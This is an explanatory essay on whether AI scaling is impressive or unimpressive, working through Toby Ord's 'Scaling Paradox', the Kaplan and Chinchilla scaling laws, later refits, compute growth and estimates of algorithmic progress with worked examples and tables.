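# Is AI scaling impressive or unimpressive? How to reconcile rapid capability gains with the weak returns in scaling laws

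## Why the same progress looks both impressive and unimpressive

Scaling means improving an AI model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude this way, and the models have improved very quickly. Few people expected this. Before the 2020s, most researchers were looking for better designs, and the idea that most of the improvement could come from size seemed simplistic.

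The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, tells this history in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2025. He calls AI scaling "shockingly impressive" in one heading and "shockingly unimpressive" in the next, and he means both. Capability has risen fast per year but slowly per unit of resources, and each further improvement has needed far more resources than the one before. The same data can therefore be used to argue that AI is speeding up or that it is slowing down.

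### The basic terms

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In an example Ord gave in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the model gets four words of a text and predicts the fifth. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

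Loss is the average error in these predictions, and lower is better. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, given the preceding words, a model assigns a probability of 10% to "really", 50% to "like" and 5% to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are about 2.3, 0.7 and 3.0, and their average, 2.0, is the loss. If the model gave "chocolate" 10% instead, the loss would be about 1.8. No model could reach zero on ordinary text, because the next word is not fully predictable. This sentence could also have ended in "cheese", for example. The loss due to this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

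Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, and training rewards success. For example, the model might attempt a sum with a known answer a hundred times, and the training program then makes the attempts that reached the right number more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. So a model can become much more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same.

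Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb, which *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) takes from earlier work on scaling, is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure listed for GPT-3 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

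OpenAI paid for that training once, but inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer, has to be paid for again with every question. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of working before it replies uses very roughly a hundred times the compute of one that answers in 500. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compares pretraining to paying for an employee's schooling, and extra inference compute to giving the employee 1,000 minutes for a client's report instead of 10.

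A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to many training runs, often to forecast a run that hasn't been done yet. Suppose a laboratory trains four small models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute and measures losses of 4.00, 3.60, 3.24 and 2.92. Each tenfold increase in compute has cut the loss by a tenth, so 10,000 units should bring it to about 2.62. This curve is a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The numbers are invented, but real curves are similar. Halving the loss would take nearly four million times the compute in this example and, by Ord's reading, about a million times on the curves that OpenAI published in 2020.

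### One series, drawn three ways

Test scores often follow a slightly different pattern, called logarithmic returns, in which each equal gain in score requires multiplying the input by the same factor. For example, a developer might use ten times as much compute every year and gain ten points on a test each time.

| Year | Training compute (units) | Test score | Points gained per extra unit of compute |
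|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 60 | 0.0011 |

The score rises in a straight line when plotted against years, tripling in four years. The same progress looks poor when plotted against compute on a linear axis from 0 to 10,000, because the first four points crowd into the left-hand tenth of the chart and the line rises only from 50 to 60 over the rest.

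The third way is to plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. This makes the line straight again. AI companies often present their results this way. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam for elite high-school students against compute on a logarithmic axis, with the caption "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". The caption is true, but a reader who skips the labels on the horizontal axis will miss how fast compute is growing.

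Logarithmic axes are useful for fitting enormous growth into a small space. Charts of Moore's law, the decades-long exponential improvement in computer chips, usually have one on the vertical axis, which shows output. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this makes progress look smaller than it is, while a logarithmic horizontal axis compresses the growth in inputs and makes progress look greater. Ord thinks that companies seldom intend to deceive when they use a logarithmic horizontal axis, and that some have confused themselves.

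The gain per year is the gain per tenfold increase in compute multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year. In the table, that is ten points times one. If the developer could only double its compute each year, the same scaling law would deliver three points a year instead of ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, which in this example would mean six or seven points a year. Rapid yearly progress therefore doesn't show that the returns to compute are good, because it may only reflect a very fast increase in compute.

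### Seventy times the compute

Ord's real example is OpenAI's series of GPT models. *The Scaling Paradox* gives their training compute as 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much as GPT-2. The figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. If it were off by up to a factor of two, the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be between 33-fold and 133-fold, which would not change the argument much.

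Some people judge these steps by the capabilities gained from the extra compute. In the abstract of a seminar, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to roughly a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to roughly a smart high-schooler. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed that comparison as the first "leap of faith" in his argument. The objection has some force, since school age isn't a unit of measurement and a model can be far ahead of a teenager at one task and behind at another. But the impression of a large jump doesn't depend on the analogy. Ord recalls GPT-3 as "worlds away from GPT-2".

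The other response begins with the factor of 70. Ord writes that in almost any other part of life, people would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would conclude that an approach was failing to scale if every visible improvement required another such increase. In the interview, Ord gives the example of a £70 bottle of wine, which should be noticeably nicer than a £1 bottle. Scaling looks even worse when measured by loss, since a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 18% under the invented power law above.

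The wine comparison is less accurate about how often the cost is paid. A second £70 bottle costs another £70, but a developer trains a model once and can then sell its use to millions of people. A closer comparison would be a vineyard that spends 70 times as much on planting and then sells better wine for years. Even that is imperfect, because models that take more training are usually larger and so cost more to run each time.

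Ord also makes a more technical argument. In computer science, if a method's resource use grows exponentially while its results improve linearly, that is usually a sign that the problem is intractable, at least for that method. This pattern is typical of brute force, such as trying every possible solution in turn. By that standard, the o1 chart is bad news. But the standard suits problems that grow without limit, and a developer may only need to reach some useful level before the money runs out. Ord gives a similar explanation for why scaling's pioneers, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, were so impressed by the scaling laws. Good performance required a larger experiment than any computer science department had ever run, which would have led an academic to look for another approach, but the pioneers saw that a company could raise the money needed, perhaps $100 million.

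### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether someone is asking how fast capability rises per year, how much it rises per unit of input, or whether the improvement is worth its price.

Few people dispute that progress has been quick. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also compared the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements both times on the benchmarks that mattered in each period.

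None of this settles the second question, because dates don't measure how much went in. The newest evidence has the same gap. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But the chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wished for one that plotted it against training compute. Without that, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute or simply used far more compute. Ord's answer to the second question, given before these figures existed, was that progress per dollar was probably getting worse on most measures. Ord did grant that the scaling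 laws are remarkably smooth and long-lasting, so the returns are predictable even though they are poor.

Whether the progress is worth its price doesn't depend on the answer to the second question. If a unit of compute in the table costs $10,000, the step from year 0 to year 1 costs $90,000. That step has by far the best return per unit, but the money is wasted if nobody has a use for a model that scores 30. The step from year 3 to year 4 costs $90 million and has the worst return per unit. But if a model needs a score of 60 to do a bookkeeper's work, and customers will pay $1 billion for that, it is easily the best purchase of the four. Ord makes the more general point that financial returns might grow much faster than technical scores, so scaling could pay off financially even when the technical gains are poor. Financial returns might also grow more slowly. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if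 ten times the compute keeps bringing in only five times the revenue, the companies may at some point be unable to fund the next step.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Answering the three questions for real models starts with reading the scaling laws correctly, counting the inputs, choosing a measure of capability and working out how loss relates to it. The next steps, before projecting the trend forward, are to separate pretraining from reinforcement learning and thinking time, check the result against the laboratories' own loss curves, and compare costs, per task and in total, with economic value.

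## Reading a scaling law: how much compute a better model costs

A reader can use a scaling law to work out how many times more compute a given improvement in loss needs. The answer depends mostly on the exponent and on whether the curve has a floor, and the two best-known laws differ on both.

### The million-fold price

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew. When a developer uses compute as efficiently as possible, their law is

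L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, because 1/0.05 is 20, and 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million.

Ord's million-fold figure comes from the published chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3. The essay for Forethought defines "accuracy" as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, which is even slower than taking the square root of compute four times (the 1/16th power). The compute required therefore grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. The data required grows as roughly the 11th power, and the number of parameters as roughly the 13th.

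Ord also applies the computer-science test of tractability here. A 20th power technically passes, because the resources required grow polynomially (as a fixed power), not exponentially. But the powers that come up in practice are rarely higher than 3, and Ord thinks a problem that needed an 11th, 13th or 20th power would rarely count as tractable.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that after one more halving of the loss, "probably it's game over". The formula suggests why. A loss of 3 requires about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a loss of 1.5 requires 8 × 10²⁴, and a loss of 0.75 requires 8 × 10³⁰. The compute for a loss of 1.5 is less than half the outside estimate for GPT-4, while the compute for 0.75 is about 400,000 times that estimate.

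Kaplan and colleagues didn't expect the law to hold that far, though. They wrote that the trend must level off because text is partly unpredictable. They also found that their law for compute eventually contradicts their law for data, since it predicts a lower loss than the available data would allow. The two cross at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7. They thought this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and expected the law to break there or earlier. So the million-fold increase in compute probably doesn't apply even to halving the loss from 3 to 1.5.

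### A curve with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the floor its own term. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test its conclusions.

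The last two terms together are the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the irreducible loss as an estimate of the text's entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, and the reducible loss as an approximation of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Suppose a developer wants to halve the reducible loss. Splitting compute optimally between model size and data keeps the last two terms of the formula in a fixed proportion, so both have to halve. Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the third takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the two factors multiply, and the developer needs about 91 times as much compute. In general, the reducible loss is proportional to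 compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.154 here.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the published formula didn't match them well. One reason was rounding, especially of β. Another was that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which that team confirmed. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These values raise the compute exponent to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, which is less than the published formula implies.

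Ord's figure for GPT-2 is 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. By the 2022 formula, the best use of that budget is a model with 3.4 billion parameters trained on 195 billion tokens of text. The model's limited size adds 0.23 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.28. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives 2.21 (the parts are rounded). The table repeats the calculation for the budgets of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and for a further 70-fold step. These are hypothetical models that use each budget optimally, which the real GPT models did not necessarily do.

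| Training compute (FLOP) | Budget of | Loss, 2022 fit | Reducible loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 refit | Reducible loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 | 2.21 | 0.52 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 1.96 | 0.27 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 1.83 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.08 |
| 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 70 times GPT-4 | 1.76 | 0.07 | 1.86 | 0.04 |

### Why the same equation looks worse and better

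Ord writes that the Chinchilla paper, if anything, makes things worse, which is correct for the total loss. Each step in the table multiplies compute by about 70, but under the 2022 fit the steps cut the total loss by 11%, then 6%, then 4%. On a log-log chart the curve flattens, whereas a pure power law would be a straight line.

The bend greatly increases the compute needed to reduce the loss. Under the 2020 law, cutting the loss by 5% always takes 2.8 times the compute. Under the 2022 fit, it takes about 5 times as much starting from GPT-2's budget and about 1,000 times as much starting from GPT-4's. Halving the total loss from any row of the table is impossible under the 2022 fit, because the result would be below the floor.

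Returns look better when measured by the reducible loss, the distance from the floor. It falls by almost half at every step, and each halving takes the same multiple of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had already given a good reason to prefer this measure. Suppose someone appends a random string of tokens to every text in the test. Nobody can predict random tokens, so every model's loss goes up by the same amount. The models are exactly as good as before, but the curve looks flatter and every percentage improvement looks smaller. They therefore suggested that the reducible loss would be more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant improvement in quality. Whether it does depends on how loss relates to ability.

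Even on the milder reading, improving accuracy takes a lot of compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the compute required grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy on the 2022 fit, or the 5.6th on the refit. Both are far below the 20th power but well above the 3rd. The absolute gains also shrink, from 0.25 to 0.13 to 0.07.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, argue that scaling still has weak returns after allowing for a floor on loss. They calculate a "running exponent", which is roughly the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% increase in resources. At the sizes of modern models, even a low floor reduces a seemingly good exponent of 1/3 to between 0.05 and 0.10, a range they call unsustainable.

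The calculation is right, but almost any method would look bad by this measure. A method whose reducible error fell to a quarter with every doubling of resources would be excellent. Yet if its total error also included a constant floor, the running exponent would still fall towards zero, because the floor would soon make up nearly all of the total. A low running exponent can therefore mean either that a model is approaching its floor slowly or that it has nearly reached it. The exponent of the reducible loss distinguishes the two cases, and at 0.15 to 0.18 it is low enough to support a weaker version of the complaint.

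### Have the exponents changed since 2020?

Much of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 exponents comes from how the two teams measured. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had trained. Like Kaplan's team, they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model, and fitted a curve with no floor. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported for their runs before adjusting for efficient use of compute.

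*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits a scaling law to six models from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same amount of text. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two.

Newer fits also give smaller exponents without a floor than with one. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted curves without a floor for three optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. All three exponents were about 0.05, as in 2020. Among fits with a floor, the values of α and β in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) imply a compute exponent of 0.176. Those in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) for AdamW, a standard optimizer, imply 0.100.

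| Fit | Floor | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | none | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023 | 1.87 | 0.176 | 51 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025 | 1.73 | 0.100 | 1,000 times |
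| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, 2026 | none | 0.05 | 1,000,000 times |

There is no sign here that returns to compute have generally improved since 2020. One exception is *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which reports a training method with a better exponent. A run with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit reached a slightly lower loss than predicted. Forecasts depend heavily on whether better algorithms often improve the exponent, but most of the known gains lower the whole curve without making it steeper.

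The spread among the fits with a floor is a bigger problem than any trend. Needing 49 times the compute leads to a very different plan from needing 1,000 times. Some of the spread may arise because the studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, which also means that the floors in the table aren't directly comparable. But the 2025 study also fitted a scaling law to models trained with a second optimizer, Muon, and got a floor of 1.81 instead of 1.73. The floor is supposed to be a property of the text, so the choice of optimizer shouldn't affect it. The gap of 0.07 is as large as the reducible loss that the 2022 fit predicts for a model with 70 times GPT-4's compute.

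### Does a high power make the problem intractable?

In computer science, tractability usually describes how the work grows with the size of the input, such as the number of stops on a delivery route. The compute in a scaling law grows with the accuracy wanted, so numerical analysis is a closer comparison. Succi and colleagues give two benchmarks from that field. A typical grid method halves its error with about 1.4 times as many points. Monte Carlo methods, which average random samples, need four times as many samples, which Succi and colleagues say is generally regarded as poor. Even a factor of 49 is terrible by that standard, so Ord's complaint still holds when the comparison is with numerical analysis.

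However, the grid benchmark gets much worse as a problem gains dimensions. In 40 dimensions, it needs 2²⁰ times as many points to halve its error, about the same million-fold increase as in the 2020 scaling law. A theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, which Succi and colleagues find convincing, predicts that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. On this theory, small exponents result from the complexity of language, so they aren't evidence that developers chose an unusually bad method. A better method may still exist, since, as Ord points out, human minds reach general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text.

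Other fields have had similar returns for decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on performance and computing power in five of them. Ten times the computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo rating points in chess, about half the difference between a master and a grandmaster, and 246 points in Go. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase cut the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In all three, performance improved steadily as computing power grew exponentially. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance across the five fields.

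Chess would fail Ord's test. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million, so a program can't play perfectly by checking every position. But chess programs went from novice level in 1957 to a rating of 3,547, above the best human rating ever of 2,882, while their computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold. Poor returns were good enough because they were predictable and the target was finite. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue used a rule of thumb of 200 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power to plan the hardware it would need to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

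Weather forecasting is an even starker example. The error of three-day forecasts in the United States fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power, this reduction of slightly less than half corresponds to about 250 million times as much computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, so the increase may well have been worth the money.

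These comparisons have two limits. First, the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. A 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 242-point gain multiplies them by about four. If ten times the computing power gives four times the odds, that is a respectable power law with an exponent of 0.6, so part of the apparent inefficiency comes from the scale. Second, Moore's law made computing power steadily cheaper while these fields were using more of it. Thompson and colleagues warn that as Moore's law ends, exponential growth in computing power will bring exponential growth in cost, and progress in many areas will probably slow. AI developers already face rising costs if they increase their compute faster than chips get cheaper.

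### Common misreadings

The lines in the 2020 charts look steep because the plotting software fitted the axes to the data, so each line runs from corner to corner. The horizontal axis covers many tenfold increases in compute, while the vertical axis covers only about a threefold change in loss. If a tenfold change took up the same length on both axes, a line with an exponent of 0.05 would slope down at about three degrees.

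A second mistake is to treat zero loss as the natural zero point. Even without a floor, half the loss doesn't mean "half as wrong" in any obvious sense. Loss is a logarithm, and undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 403 to 20. The same millionfold increase in compute can therefore look like a halving or a 20-fold reduction, depending on whether we measure loss or perplexity.

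Exponents are also easy to mix up. The 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula applies to parameters alone, and someone who mistook it for the compute exponent would expect to halve the reducible loss with 8 times the compute instead of 91 times. Small errors in an exponent matter too. With Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted exponent of 0.057, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute, less than a fifth of the increase needed at 0.050.

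The most serious mistake is to trust a curve far beyond the data behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues found this in their own data, where projections from very small models disagreed with projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on the original data. The formula described the runs well when fitted to all of them. But when it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the larger runs got worse as the gap in compute grew. The gap in the study's main test was only 50-fold.

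The worked table goes much further than that. The largest fixed budget in the 2022 experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the GPT-4 row assumes almost 7,000 times as much compute and the last row more than 400,000 times as much. The refit predicts a reducible loss of 0.04 in the last row, but the standard error on the floor alone is 0.03. A model with that much compute might therefore be almost at the floor or nearly twice as far above it as the table shows.

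## Counting the inputs: compute, algorithms and spending by year

A scaling law gives the factor by which compute must grow to improve a model by a given amount. The speed of progress also depends on how quickly developers increase compute and how much more performance they learn to get from each operation.

### Exponential inputs, steady progress

Suppose that capability S has logarithmic returns to training compute C, and that compute grows by a factor of g every year from a starting level of C₀. After t years,

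S = a + b log₁₀ C = a + b log₁₀(C₀ × gᵗ)

S = (a + b log₁₀ C₀) + (b log₁₀ g) × t

The first bracket is constant, so capability rises in a straight line, gaining b log₁₀ g points a year. Even if b, the return on each tenfold increase in compute, is very low, the line stays straight as long as g stays the same. Weak returns are therefore compatible with steady progress as long as compute keeps growing exponentially.

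According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Other models have gained 6 points a year. In the formula, a steeper line means a higher b or a higher g. If faster growth in training compute were the only cause, compute would have had to grow about 43-fold a year for the reasoning models, compared with fivefold for the others. It didn't, so something else must also have improved the reasoning models.

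Loss follows a power law in compute, so exponential growth in compute lowers it by a fixed percentage each year. Ord's essay for Forethought gives the growth rates needed for a first estimate. Compute was growing fourfold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms, was therefore growing 12-fold a year. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, the loss falls by 12% a year (12^−0.050 ≈ 0.88). With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, the reducible loss falls by 32% a year and halves in a little under two years.

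### Five times the compute for 3.5 times the money

In a newer estimate from November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, a 70-fold increase takes about 2.6 years, close to the gap between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Longer training runs also help explain the difference, as Epoch AI found that their duration has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

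The table puts these rates together with Ord's threefold yearly gain from algorithms and the Chinchilla exponent. Everything starts at 1.

| Year | Training cost | Training compute | Effective compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 12 | 25 | 225 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 43 | 125 | 3,375 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 150 | 625 | 50,625 | 0.19 |

Reducible loss falls by 34% every year, while spending grows 150-fold over the whole period. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for just under half of the growth in effective compute, algorithms for about two-fifths, and hardware for the rest. Ord admires how quickly the companies have built data centres but counts that growth as a cost, which the table supports.

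A company's total compute bill covers experiments and serving customers as well as its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that this bill has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading laboratories can outpace that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this may last only a few more years.

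### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same performance. If one model needed 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some score and another needed 10²³ a year later, the estimated improvement in algorithms is threefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. The estimate includes anything other than more compute that helps a model, such as better data.

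Ord's factor of three traces back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to over 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

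Anson Ho, the first author, later described the weaknesses of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 2024 model wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. A simpler method is to pick a score and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute, but few models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Projecting that difference over a year gives an implausible improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times.

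The highest serious estimates come from this method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress of 16 to 60 times a year from models released between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training. A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

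The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how soon a competitor can match an existing model cheaply. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't help a laboratory surpass the best existing model, so catch-up rates are the wrong input for forecasting frontier progress.

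Experiments avoid some of these problems by comparing old and new methods directly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an open model design and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 1.57 each year.

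Another source is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This 31-fold speedup, more than sixfold a year, partly reflects catching up, because the contest started behind the state of the art. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7× faster and adapted techniques 3.0×, while ideas invented during the contest contributed only 1.6×. Two analyses that METR cites start from the original training of GPT-2 in 2019, and both estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

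METR later estimated that even these gains took about 16 hours of human labour for each 1% of speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, with newer designs and data | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
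| Speedrun analyses cited by METR | Loss of a small model | 2019–2026 | 1.6–1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Capability, including later stages of training | Recent years | 10× (80% range 2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including later stages of training | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The low figures describe small models, and the high ones include reinforcement learning and other later training that need not lower pretraining loss, so averaging them would be a mistake. For pretraining loss, the relevant estimates are between about 1.6 and 3. The choice within this range has a limited effect because the exponent is so low. Fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the reducible loss by 27% a year when combined with a 1.6-fold gain from algorithms, and by 34% when combined with a threefold gain.

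### A lower constant or better returns?

Ord argues that algorithmic progress doesn't change how quickly compute requirements grow with quality. If better quality required exponentially more compute before a year of improvements, it still does afterwards, though each level of quality takes a third as much compute. On the Chinchilla curve, halving the reducible loss would still take 91 times the compute.

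In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is true of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the network design that has dominated language modelling since 2017, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the modern components had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

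The team then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's compute advantage grew as the models improved, which means it has a better scaling exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times the Transformer's compute to get within 2.5.

Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360× since the LSTM. This is the product of three factors: 352× from the switch to Transformers, 3.7× from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to how developers should divide compute between model size and data, and 2.6× from everything else. The correction also matters more at larger scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20×.

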